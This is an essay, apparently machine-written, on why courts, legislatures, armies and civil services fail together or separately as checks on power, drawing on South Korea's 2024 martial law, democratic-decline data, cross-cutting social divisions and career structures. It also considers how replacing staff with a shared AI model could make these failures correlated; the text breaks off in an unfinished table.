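# What made human-staffed checks on power fail independently of one another

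## What it means for checks on power to fail independently

A check on power is a person or institution that can stop, delay, expose or punish an abuse by those who rule. Courts, legislatures, armies, civil services, unions and newspapers have all served as checks, and in each, many people had to decide for themselves what to do. Several checks protect a country better than one only if they do not all fail together. Whether they fail together depends on how alike the people in them are, whom those people answer to and what they rely on. AI systems are now taking over parts of this work, which gives practical importance to an old question in political theory about where the independence of these institutions came from and how much of it needs people.

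### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, though the country was not at war. He had long been in conflict with the opposition majority in the National Assembly, which had put forward 22 impeachment motions against officials and was cutting his budget. The Constitutional Court later removed him, and *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of its verdict, describes what happened. Just before the declaration, Yoon spoke briefly to the prime minister and nine cabinet members without letting them state a view. The martial law decree banned the activities of the Assembly and the political parties. Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon rang the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers got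 in by climbing over the wall, but others never did. Yoon told the commander of the army's special forces that the lawmakers inside seemed to be short of a quorum, and that the troops should break down the doors and drag everyone out.

South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly demand an end to martial law, and the members who had reached the chamber voted to do so. President Yoon complied. Martial law had lasted about six hours, as The New Indian Express reported in *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026).

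The Constitutional Court credited the speed of that vote to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". Many people had made separate decisions to resist or hold back. People came to the Assembly and got in the way. Field commanders and soldiers carried out their orders slowly or in part. Even officers whom a Seoul court later convicted had limited what they did, according to Choi Ki-cheol's court report *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (2026). Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, passed on an order to pull lawmakers out but had told his troops to go unarmed. Park An-su, the army chief of staff, issued the decree but forbade the special forces to use Tasers or blank rounds. Jeong Seong-woo, a division head in military counterintelligence, asked his command's lawyers to review his orders, objected to his superiors several times and told the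 troops he had sent out not to enter any building, as Choi recounts in *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄* (2026). Journalists also kept reporting. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had discussed cutting off electricity and water to some media outlets, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026).

Other checks failed that night. The cabinet did not stop the declaration, and Han pressed ministers to sign the decree. The police leadership closed the Assembly. Around 90 lawmakers from Yoon's own party missed the vote, and prosecutors later accused their floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, of obstructing the vote by moving a party meeting three times. A court acquitted him in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Daegu mayor acquitted of obstructing martial law vote*, 2026). The justice minister had officials assess how many detainees the prisons could hold. JURIST's *Former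 South Korea justice minister sentenced to 25 years imprisonment* gives the court's findings against him.

The five or six institutions that blocked Yoon depended on one another. The Assembly had the legal power to end martial law but no force to protect its members while they voted, so it needed the troops to be slow. They were slow partly because citizens were in front of them. The Constitutional Court could try the president only after the Assembly had impeached him, which took two attempts because the first motion never came to a vote. The criminal courts drew on the testimony of Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander who had sent his men into the Assembly and co-operated with investigators from early on.

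The courts were the slowest of these checks. All eight sitting justices voted to remove Yoon on 4 April 2025, 111 days after his impeachment, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It also sentenced his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to 12, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a separate case, the first of the martial law cases to become final, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's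 Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the High Court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23. That case concerned drones that Yoon had sent over North Korea to provoke an attack and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

Outcomes vary further down the chain of command. In September 2026 five senior commanders received sentences of nine to 18 years. In October another panel acquitted eight officers, including Jeong, because it found no proof that they knew of the plan or meant to subvert the constitution. In November the Supreme Court set aside Han's 15-year sentence and ordered a retrial. It held that he was guilty for what he did after the declaration but not for what he did before it. A week later it upheld Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge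 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges*, 2026). Judges who weigh each charge separately would probably produce a mixed record like this one, but the record does not prove that these judges did so.

### Two kinds of independence

A check fails when it could have acted against an abuse and did not. Cho, the police chief, is a clear example. At the last hearing of his appeal, he said he regretted not opposing his orders. A check also fails when someone stops it by force. If soldiers had emptied the chamber, the Assembly would have failed as a check even though it still had the legal power to end martial law.

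People who call a court or a newspaper "independent" usually mean that it is independent from the ruler, who cannot dictate what it does. A ruler destroys this independence by capture, which means gaining control of a check through bribes, threats, appointments or favours.

Checks are mutually independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. They can be free of the president's control and still lack this independence. For example, a president might have no say over the appointment, pay or dismissal of judges, public prosecutors or the legislature's legal advisers, but all these officials might have studied under the same few professors, who taught that no court may review a declaration of emergency. (Yoon's side made this argument, and the Constitutional Court rejected it.) If the president then declares a false emergency, the judges decline to hear the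 case, the prosecutors bring no charges and the advisers tell the legislators that nothing can be done, even though nobody has bribed or threatened anyone. The professors' doctrine is a common cause, a single event or influence that makes several checks fail together.

Checks that fail independently can also both fail. A ruler might bribe the chief judge and silence the leading newspaper with unrelated blackmail. The public would then lose both checks, even though neither failure made the other more likely.

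### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose that five checks face the same attempted abuse, that each fails with probability 0.3, and that the abuse succeeds only if all five fail. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. If the checks are mutually independent, their probabilities multiply:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.3^5 = 0.00243

The ruler gets through about once in 400 attempts.

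Now add a common cause that occurs with probability 0.1 and fells all five checks whenever it occurs. Each check is to look exactly as reliable as before, so its overall failure rate stays at 0.3. The common cause already accounts for 0.1 of that. The remainder has to come from failures in the other 90% of cases, where each check fails on its own with some probability q:

0.1 + 0.9 × q = 0.3, so q = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.222

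All five fail either because the common cause occurred or because it did not and all five happened to fail separately:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^5 ≈ 0.1 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.1005

That is about 41 times the independent figure. An inspector who examined the checks one at a time would see no difference between the two countries, since every check in both fails 30% of the time. Examining pairs would not help much. Two checks fail together in 9% of cases if they are independent and in about 14% with the common cause, a correlation of roughly 0.26, which many people would call weak.

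Nearly all of the 0.1005 comes from the common cause, so adding more checks barely lowers it. Doubling the number of checks to ten would reduce the risk to about six in a million if they failed independently, but with the common cause it stays at 0.10. Halving the probability of the common cause lowers the risk for five checks to about 0.05, even if each check still fails 30% of the time overall.

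The 41-fold gap depends on the assumption that a single surviving check is enough to stop the ruler. South Korea gives reason to doubt this, since the Assembly's vote might have come to nothing if the soldiers had been quick. The same model gives quite different results when the ruler can win without defeating every check:

| The ruler wins if | Independent checks | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
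| all five fail | 0.0024 | 0.10 |
| at least four fail | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| at least three fail | 0.163 | 0.169 |

The common cause hardly matters in the bottom row. Mutual independence helps most where any one check can block an abuse alone, and much less where several checks must all work to block it.

Checks can also lose their independence from one another without any outside cause, because one depends on another. Suppose an army and a legislature each fail with probability 0.3, but when the army fails by obeying the ruler, the legislature fails 80% of the time because soldiers keep its members out. Both then fail in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases, compared with 9% if they were independent. For the legislature's overall failure rate to stay at 30%, it would have to fail in only about 9% of the cases where the army does not obey. The legislature would therefore have a good record only as long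 as the army did.

### The order in which institutions decline

No dataset records how often human checks on power fail at the same time. The closest evidence concerns the order in which they decline. It comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which country experts score political institutions year by year. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) uses these scores to study all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy's core institutions declined substantially. Democracy broke down in 62 of them and survived in the other seven.

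They followed 31 indicators: seven on the limits that courts, legislatures and other state bodies place on the government, 13 on the media and civil society, and 11 on elections and parties. For each pair, they compared which indicator scored higher over the course of the episode. Scores mostly fall during an episode, so the one that scores higher more than half the time generally falls later. They added up these comparisons to rank the indicators by the order in which they fall.

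Courts and legislatures declined first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. This partly surprised the researchers, who had expected the media and civil society to decline first, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 account of how democracies collapse. In countries with longer experience of democracy, the media and civil society decline earlier than they do elsewhere, perhaps because courts and legislatures there are harder to weaken. Since 1994, the indicators for courts and elections have tended to fall earlier than before, and those for the media and civil society later. A revised version of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same general order, with little difference between cases where democracy survived and cases where it broke down.

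When checks on power fail one after another, the order alone doesn't show whether they failed independently. In some countries, the ruler may have had to deal with each check separately because defeating one did not defeat the others. But each defeat could also have led to the next. For example, a legislature under the ruler's control might have appointed obedient judges, who then let the government close newspapers. In the arithmetic above, the first case corresponds to separate failures, while the second resembles the example of the army and the legislature.

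Sato and colleagues also deliberately leave out how much time passed between one decline and the next, so that they can compare slow episodes with fast ones. Before the 1990s, many episodes were coups, foreign invasions or the sudden creation of one-party states. These are common causes in the strict sense, since a single one can bring down a parliament, its courts and its press within days. Recent episodes have mostly been gradual and led by elected governments. If the checks in these countries share a cause of failure, it probably works more slowly, for example through a governing party that wins repeated elections and fills one post after another.

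Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes. If five independent checks all had to fail before a democracy broke down, each would need a failure rate of about 98% to produce that count. Selection explains some of this, because a country whose checks stopped the first attempt may never have declined far enough to enter the data. Van Lit points out that studies of the subject rarely compare countries that slid towards autocracy with countries that did not. The fairest reading of the V-Dem evidence is that human checks often fail at different points in the process, and that once several have begun to fail, the others are in serious danger. The evidence does not support multiplying their failure rates as if the checks failed independently.

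### Degrees of AI substitution

AI substitution means AI systems doing some or all of the work that people in an institution used to do. How much of that work they take over matters a good deal for both kinds of independence.

An AI system assists when a person uses it to search, summarise or draft but still makes the decision. A judge may read a model's summary of the evidence and then rule against the government. The judge's conscience, career and loyalties still influence the ruling, but the judge's information may come from a different source. On the night of 3 December, Jeong took his doubts to his own command's lawyers. If officers in every branch had put the same question to the same AI model, one wrong answer about the legality of the decree could have reached all of them within minutes.

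Partial replacement leaves some decisions to AI systems and others to people. A tax office might let a system settle routine cases and pass disputed ones to staff. Or it might require human sign-off, where a named person must approve each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. How strong a check this is depends on whether the person has the time, knowledge and standing to say no. If one official approves 2,000 decisions a day, the arrangement is in practice close to full replacement, where no one inside the institution decides anything.

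Fully replacing soldiers with automated systems removes the opportunity for the foot-dragging that the Constitutional Court credited in South Korea. Soldiers who disliked their orders could delay without announcing a refusal, and rulers have generally needed the co-operation of many such people. An automated force would be slow to clear a parliament only if its developers had made it so, or if it malfunctioned. However, developers might build a system to refuse an order that frightened conscripts would have obeyed, and it would then refuse everywhere.

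The earlier arithmetic can be extended to give a rough idea of how much risk is added when several institutions adopt the same model. Assume that AI systems are as reliable as the people they replace, so each check still fails 30% of the time, but that a shared fault makes all the AI-staffed checks fail together with probability 0.1. Without that fault, each AI-staffed check fails independently with probability 0.222. Assume also that the human-staffed checks remain independent of the fault and of one another, although the V-Dem evidence suggests this overstates their independence. If AI systems fully staff three of the five checks, all five fail with probability (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^3) × 0.3^2, or about 0.010, which is four times the original 0.0024. With four checks replaced the probability is 0.031, and with all five it is 0.10. How often different AI models err together is an empirical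 question, and 0.1 may be too high or too low. But to bring the risk back to 0.0024 with all five checks replaced, the shared fault would have to occur in fewer than one attempt in 400, however reliable each system was in other respects.

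## Social groups that overlap instead of lining up

If a ruler's appeal to one religion or class wins over officers, judges and editors, the checks they provide fail together. How far the appeal spreads depends partly on whether the society's divisions line up. Political scientists call a lasting division between religions, classes, regions or parties a cleavage. Two cleavages cross-cut when knowing a person's side in one doesn't help predict their side in the other, and they reinforce each other when the sides coincide. If Catholics and Protestants are equally likely to be rich, a ruler who seizes the property of the rich gains both supporters and opponents in each church.

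### Simmel, Truman and Lipset

In a 1908 essay known in English as *The Web of Group-Affiliations*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that medieval memberships often nested inside one another, so that a man belonged to a guild and through it to a town. Modern people join a profession, a church and a club separately. Each separate membership makes a person's combination of groups rarer, until hardly anyone else shares it. Ten unrelated divisions with two sides each produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

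David Truman, an American political scientist, used overlapping membership to explain why interest groups restrain themselves. If a union's leaders demand a tax on church property, members who also go to church will object, and the leaders must soften the demand or risk a split. In *The Governmental Process* (1951) Truman applied the same reasoning to government, because legislators and other officials keep their group memberships when they take office. A ruler's order to a thousand officials therefore reaches people with many different reasons to dislike it.

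In *Political Man* (1960), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that democracy is more likely to last where people's affiliations pull them in different political directions. Someone with friends and interests on both sides has a reason to want the losing side treated decently. In the election surveys Lipset drew on, such voters were less partisan but also more likely to lose interest and not vote. Whether such hesitation helps check power depends on the office. A soldier who can't decide slows an order down, as happened in Seoul, but an undecided judge leaves the order in force.

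### Measuring overlap

Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, turned the idea into a score between 0 and 1. It starts from a table that counts how many people belong to each combination of groups:

cross-cuttingness = 1 − V, where V = √(χ² / (n × m))

V is Cramér's V, a standard measure of how closely two classifications match. Each cell has an actual count and an expected count, which is the count it would have if the divisions were unrelated. χ² is the sum, over all cells, of the squared difference between the two counts divided by the expected count. n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

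Take a country of 1,000 people, half of them Catholic and half Protestant, half working class and half middle class. Here the two divisions coincide:

| | Working class | Middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 500 | 0 |
| Protestant | 0 | 500 |

Unrelated divisions would put 250 people in each cell. Every cell is off by 250, so χ² = 4 × 250²/250 = 1,000. Since m = 1, V = √(1,000/1,000) = 1 and the score is 0. In a second country the divisions are unrelated:

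| | Working class | Middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 250 | 250 |
| Protestant | 250 | 250 |

Now χ² and V are both 0 and the score is 1. A country between the two, with 400 people in each large cell and 100 in each small one, has χ² = 360, V = 0.6 and a score of 0.4.

Suppose the ruler attacks Protestants one year and the middle class the next. In the first country both attacks hurt the same 500 people and spare the other 500, while in the second they hurt 750 and spare only 250. If the second country had a third, unrelated division and the ruler attacked one side of it too, only 125 people would escape all three attacks. But a single attack hurts 500 people in either country, so overlap gives much less protection against a ruler who needs to attack only one group.

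The same tables show how cleavages affect whether institutions are independent of one another. If an army recruited only from the working class and a newspaper employed only Catholics, every soldier in the first country would also be a Catholic, and a ruler who appealed to Catholics could win over both institutions entirely. In the second country, the same appeal could still win over the newspaper but would split the army. Reinforcing cleavages can also set institutions against each other. If the courts in the first country employed only the middle class, every judge would be a Protestant, and the appeal would win over none of them. The ruler would then have a strong motive to replace the judges.

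Selway's score depends on which groups are counted. In a 1996 survey of 1,088 people in Switzerland, German and French speakers were both split between Protestants and Catholics, but 185 of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic. He gives language and religion there a score of 0.704, counting every group in the survey, including one Buddhist and one Hindu. The additional categories raise m in his formula from 1 to 4. With only the three main languages and two main churches, the same answers give a score of about 0.57.

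A high score can also mean that one of the divisions hardly exists. Latin America has the highest regional average for ethnicity and religion, 0.90, which Selway attributes to the dominance of Catholicism. Where almost everyone belongs to one church, religion gives people little reason to side with members of another ethnic group against their own. The score also treats all divisions as equally important politically, and it compares only two at a time.

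### Civil wars and joking cousins

In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, Gubler and Selway (2012) used data from more than 100 countries to study how ethnic structure affects the outbreak of civil war. They argue that rebel leaders struggle where ethnicity cross-cuts other divisions because potential fighters are less likely to identify with nationalist goals, leaders have less social control over them, and communication within the group is weaker. In *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting*, Houle, Kenny and Park (2019) likewise argue that ethnic mobilisation is easier where ethnic and class divisions coincide, partly because people then tend to have separate social networks.

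A ruler who tries to rally one ethnic group inside the army would probably meet the same obstacles as a rebel. Citizens who try to organise against the ruler would probably meet them too, so the net effect on abuses of power is hard to predict. Selway's cross-national scores cover only 37 of the 61 countries where a civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008, and many of the surveys behind them date from the 1990s and 2000s. Wars fought before the surveys may have caused low scores by driving people from mixed towns and so pushing groups apart.

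Mali has many ethnic groups, but its parties do not form along ethnic lines, and ethnicity is a poor guide to how people vote. Malians also have an institution called cousinage, or joking kinship, that links families by surname. A Keita meeting a Coulibaly for the first time may greet them with a standard set of insults and jokes, because tradition makes the two families cousins. The Keita are Malinké and the Coulibaly are Bambara, so the tie crosses an ethnic line.

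Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, set out the design and predictions before seeing the main results. He and Lauren Harrison filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech, then showed it to people across the capital, Bamako. They varied only the politician's surname, which they assigned at random. A viewer called Keita might hear that he was a Sissoko (same ethnic group, cousin), a Diané (same group, not a cousin), a Coulibaly (different group, cousin) or a Diallo (different group, not a cousin). One further group of viewers heard no surname, and another heard their own. Everyone then rated the speech and the candidate.

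Dunning and Harrison (2009) found in *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* that a shared ethnic group and a cousin tie each made a politician's promises more credible, but neither became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate. The researchers assigned surnames at random, so the surnames probably caused these differences. However, viewers in early trials often misjudged who counted as a cousin, so the main experiment used only ties that nearly everyone recognised. Weaker ties may well have less effect.

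Rating a stranger on a screen is also very different from refusing an order. Mali's army overthrew the government in 2012, 2020 and 2021, so the ties that softened ethnic voting did not prevent coups. Evidence from Kyrgyzstan is less favourable even on relations between ethnic groups. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011) used survey experiments there to argue that cross-cutting cleavages are not enough to produce co-operation, and that much depends on exactly how the groups divide.

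### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi party

Germany in the 1920s had dense networks of choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies, and people joined the Nazi party at higher rates in towns with more clubs per head. Truman's argument suggests instead that a country full of clubs should be hard to capture, because so many people belong to several groups at once. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) counted 22,127 associations in the directories of 229 towns and compared them with Nazi membership records. In towns with an above-median number of clubs per head, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 in the other towns. After allowing for town size and the shares of Catholics and manual workers, they found that one standard deviation more clubs per head was associated with at least 15% faster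 entry into the party.

Towns with active gymnastics and singing associations in the 1860s, long before the Nazi party existed, had more clubs in the 1920s and also more Nazi recruits. This makes it more plausible that clubs helped the party recruit, and less likely that towns founded more clubs because they had Nazi sympathies. Some older local trait could still explain both the clubs and the recruits.

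Overlapping membership helped the Nazi Party spread. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to a white-collar employees' association and two gymnastics clubs. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for it. In a study that Satyanath and colleagues cite, isolated party members with four or more civic connections were 18 times more likely to found a successful local branch than those with none. A person with several memberships may feel torn between them, as Truman expected, but can also carry a message from one group to the next, bringing separate groups under the same influence.

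The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguishes bridging groups, which bring different people together, from bonding groups, which tie similar people more closely. His account implies that chess clubs should have protected democracy and exclusive gentlemen's clubs might have harmed it. Satyanath and colleagues found that the Nazi Party recruited faster where either kind of group was more common. The estimates were somewhat larger for bonding groups, but the difference was mostly too uncertain to rely on.

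The political setting mattered more. Outside Prussia, the link between clubs and recruitment was strong in states with unstable governments and absent in states with stable ones. In Prussia, the largest state, it was small and statistically insignificant. Democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932. They banned party uniforms in public, cracked down on paramilitary units and forbade Hitler to speak for long periods. Stable states may have differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that clubs are safer where other institutions work. This protection was still vulnerable to the national government, which removed Prussia's government in July 1932.

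Groups with firm political commitments also seem to have been harder to recruit. Catholics and manual workers joined the Nazis less often than others, and both had rival parties of their own. Many Catholics socialised in Church-run organisations, which the researchers did not count. Most of the clubs they did count saw themselves as apolitical, so they had no obvious reason to turn Nazis away.

This fits poorly with the theory of cross-cutting cleavages, since the Catholic camp resisted partly because religion, party and social life lined up. But such a camp depends heavily on its leaders. In March 1933 the Catholic Centre Party voted for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

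### When party absorbs other identities

Partisan sorting means that people's religion, race, region and other identities increasingly match their party. In *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), the political scientist Lilliana Mason traces this process in the United States. The parties used to be more mixed, and a churchgoer or a white Southerner might feel at home in either. As these identities lined up, she argues, supporters became angrier and more biased against the other side, even when their policy opinions were no more extreme. People with mixed identities reacted more calmly to political threats.

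In the earlier arithmetic, sorting moves a country from the second table towards the first, and it affects every institution that recruits from the public. Suppose a president breaks the law, and judges, officers and officials from the president's party all learn that their friends, neighbours and fellow worshippers approve. Each of them would risk most of their social life by objecting. Staff from the other party risk less by objecting, but the president's supporters will find it easier to dismiss them as enemies. Sorting can therefore weaken several checks without the ruler bribing or threatening anyone. It also makes opponents more active, which may strengthen a legislature or protest movement they control.

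Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, found that education now shapes who votes for green and socially liberal parties in Western Europe, and who votes for traditionalist and nationalist ones. Courts, ministries and newspapers mostly hire graduates. If graduates increasingly vote alike, these institutions will become more similar politically even if each chooses its own staff.

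### Staff without a church, class or region

An AI model belongs to no church, class or region. A ruler can't win it over by appealing to a shared religion, and it has no neighbours who would shun it for applying the law. This could be an advantage in a country where religion, class, region and party line up. A model that decides pension claims has no party friends to favour, though it could still favour one party if its training has given it a political lean.

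The people who make and use the model do have loyalties. Developers choose its training data and write its rules, and officials tell it what to do. If the developers come from similar backgrounds, they may all overlook the same harm, and every office that uses the model will overlook it too. A varied staff is more likely to include someone who notices the harm.

In a ministry whose 1,000 clerks match the second table, an order to cut Protestants' pensions would go to 500 Protestant clerks. The other 500 clerks, all Catholic, would have to cut the pensions of some people from their own class. Some of these clerks would probably delay, object or warn the people affected. If one model processed all the claims instead, the ruler would need only its compliance and that of the few people who control it.

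The substitution does not change the religion or class of anyone outside the ministry. Protestants can still vote, sue and protest, and Catholics who share their workplaces or unions may join them. Selway's score for the country would stay the same, because he measures the population and not the people in office. Over time, the population might change too. Workplaces are one place where people of different faiths and parties spend time together, so if AI systems replaced enough staff, fewer people might form the ties that make a society's groups overlap.

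## Separate recruitment, training and careers

A court and an army in the same country recruit from the same population, but they select different people and reward them for different things. A lieutenant who wants to become a colonel has to impress senior officers, while a judge's next post may depend on people outside the army. A ruler who controls careers in one institution may therefore have no such power over the other. How far this is true depends on who selects, trains, promotes and dismisses the people in each.

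### Routes into office

| Post | Who selects | Training | Who promotes | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-court judge, Japan | The cabinet, from a Supreme Court list | A national law institute with an entrance exam | The courts' own personnel office | An impeachment court; the cabinet can also decline to reappoint |
| High Court judge, England and Wales | An independent commission | Long experience as a lawyer | Selection panels for the higher courts | The monarch, if both Houses of Parliament ask |
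| Army officer, United States | Military academies, university programmes and officer schools | The same | Boards of senior officers, subject to the president and Senate | Courts martial and boards of officers; the president can take away a command |
| Civil servant, Britain | Departments, by open competition | University, then the job itself | Senior officials | The department, within employment law |
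| Member of Congress, United States | Party voters, then all voters | None required | Party leaders, who influence committee seats | Voters, or two-thirds of the chamber |

*Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2001) describes the career judiciary in the first row. Only 1% to 4% of candidates passed the institute's entrance exam. Those who became judges usually did so in their late twenties and changed posts about every three years. A typical judge might go from a district court in Osaka to a high court in Sendai, then to a family court branch in Miyazaki. The Secretariat, a personnel office staffed by career judges, decides which judges work in Tokyo, which go to provincial branches and how fast each judge's pay rises.

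English judges join the bench in mid-career, having risen as lawyers with little involvement from the state. Whoever appoints a lawyer of 50 can look at 25 years of her work, but has little to offer or threaten her with afterwards. In Japan, a graduate can become a judge at 27, when those appointing him know almost nothing about his politics, but they then control nearly 40 years of his postings and pay rises. A ruler who wanted obedient judges would therefore concentrate on appointments in England and on promotions in Japan.

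Routes into office also attract different people. Someone who enjoys campaigning may dislike barracks life, and someone who passes a hard law exam may be bad at winning votes. Training then gives each group its own habits and professional duties. France brought several routes together in one school, the École nationale d'administration, where four of the Fifth Republic's eight presidents studied. Its top graduates could join the Council of State, which hears legal challenges to government decisions. A minister, the official who drafted the minister's decree and the judge who reviewed it might all have had the same teachers. President Macron, a graduate, replaced the school in 2022.

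### Madison's separate channels

The framers of the United States constitution tried to keep the routes into each branch of government separate. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this would require the people to choose legislators, judges and the president through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". Madison made an exception for judges, because the job needs special qualifications and because people with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also wanted each branch's pay to be outside the others' control. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, he thought, their independence in everything else would exist in name only.

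Officeholders also needed a personal motive to resist. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that a senator who defended the Senate's powers should also have his own at stake. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he wanted it split into two houses elected in different ways.

The US Constitution set up separate ways of filling federal offices. Voters elected the House of Representatives every two years. State legislatures chose senators for six years, a third of them every two years, and special electors chose the president for four. The president nominated federal judges, who served for life once the Senate had approved them. A faction with no senators could sweep the House in one election, but it needed at least two rounds of Senate selection to win a majority there. The methods became less separate in 1913, when the Seventeenth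 Amendment let voters choose senators.

### When one party fills every branch

Madison assumed that politicians would care about the power of their own branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, attacked this assumption in their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". A senator from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds and loses when a scandal damages the party, so her ambition gives her a reason to protect him. They are elected separately, but their party gives them a shared interest, and voters' loyalty to it becomes a common cause of failure. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

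New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists investigations that support the objection. Democrats controlled the Senate when it investigated Richard Nixon over Watergate, when the Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies under Gerald Ford, and when Congress looked into Ronald Reagan's secret arms sales to Iran. The article's claim that none of this would have happened under one-party control is harder to establish, because Democrats also controlled the Senate in 1966, when the Democratic senator William Fulbright held televised hearings challenging the war in Vietnam under Lyndon Johnson, a fellow Democrat.

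Gregory Elinson, a legal scholar, gives such splits more weight. After studying the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and several big reform bills, he argues that disagreement within parties is central to how far a president can threaten Congress's authority. South Korea's vote to end martial law offers some support. The opposition supplied most of the votes, but 18 members of Yoon's own party joined them. Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract on Election Law Blog, points out that parties and electoral systems can also separate powers that a constitution joins. In a parliamentary system, for example, a prime minister without a majority may face more resistance than a president whose party holds both houses.

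The party objection applies less to judges, at least where they serve for life. In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over his White House tapes, and three of the eight justices who took part were his own appointees. Madison had predicted that permanent tenure would stop judges from depending on whoever appointed them. But a president who fills enough seats with committed allies may not need any power over them afterwards.

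### Officials who do not owe their jobs to politicians

Civil servants handle far more decisions than judges or legislators, and politicians can often influence their careers directly. The political scientists Carl Dahlström and Victor Lapuente argue in *Organizing Leviathan* (2017) that governments are less corrupt when politicians and officials have separate careers. An official who needs the minister's favour has a reason to keep quiet about wrongdoing by the minister's friends. If officials instead answer to their professional peers, and ministers to voters, they can expose each other with less risk to their own careers.

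This would make the two groups more independent of each other as well as of the ruler. *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks* (Charron, Dahlström and colleagues, 2016) tested the argument across Europe. In a survey, more than 18,000 public employees in 212 regions rated on a ten-point scale whether success in the public sector comes from hard work or from luck and connections. The researchers compared the regional averages with 1.4 million public contracts from 2009 to 2013. They treated the share of contracts that attracted only one bid, in markets that should have had competition, as a sign of possible corruption.

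Each extra point towards hard work went with a single-bidding rate 9 to 14 percentage points lower. Hamburg scored 5.17 and received only one bid on 5% of its contracts, while Thuringia scored 3.84 and received only one bid on 11%. Allowing for national differences such as press freedom and the age of the democracy reduced the estimate to between 5 and 9 points. The researchers calculated that raising every weaker region to Baden-Württemberg's level would save the European Union 13 to 20 billion euros a year.

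The influence could run the other way, because people who see corruption around them may conclude that connections matter. To address this, Charron and colleagues used literacy in 1880 and the share of Protestants to isolate differences in careers that arose long before the contracts, and the result held. However, old differences in schooling or religion could also affect corruption in other ways, such as through trust between citizens. The survey question is also an indirect measure, since it covers luck as well as connections but not who makes appointments.

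When public employees depend on politicians for their jobs, threats of dismissal can keep evidence from both the press and the courts, as happened in Spain's Gürtel case. The case involved a series of corrupt contracts that cost an estimated €449 million. Public employees testified that superiors told them which contractor had to win and threatened to dismiss them if they complained. Some feared that the shoddy work would collapse, yet they told neither journalists nor judges. The Basque Country started out about as politicised as other Spanish regions, but in 1983 it gave the selection of civil servants to an autonomous institute. It now ranks as the least corrupt region in Spain.

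The habits that prevent officials from favouring a contractor may not prevent the closing of a parliament, which is a much larger abuse. The European evidence is still the best available on whether separate careers change how large numbers of officials behave.

### Japanese judges who ruled against the government

Promotion by peers protects officials only if politicians have no power over those peers. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed Japan without interruption from 1955 to 1993. Its prime ministers appointed the Supreme Court, which supervised the Secretariat. The prime ministers usually chose justices in their early sixties, who had to retire at 70 and so had little time to change their views. American presidents, who can't count on their party staying in office, prefer younger justices who will still be serving after they leave office.

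The LDP could not select lower-court judges by their political views, because nobody knows what a 27-year-old will believe in 20 years. Chance alone should have given Japan a substantial minority of judges who ruled against the party. Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested whether career incentives explain why so few did. They followed judges for ten years after politically sensitive rulings and measured how much of that time each spent in prestigious administrative posts and how much in branch offices, which most judges found embarrassing. They controlled for seniority, university, exam failures, output and earlier postings.

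| Dispute | Judges studied | Judges who went against the LDP's position | What followed for them |
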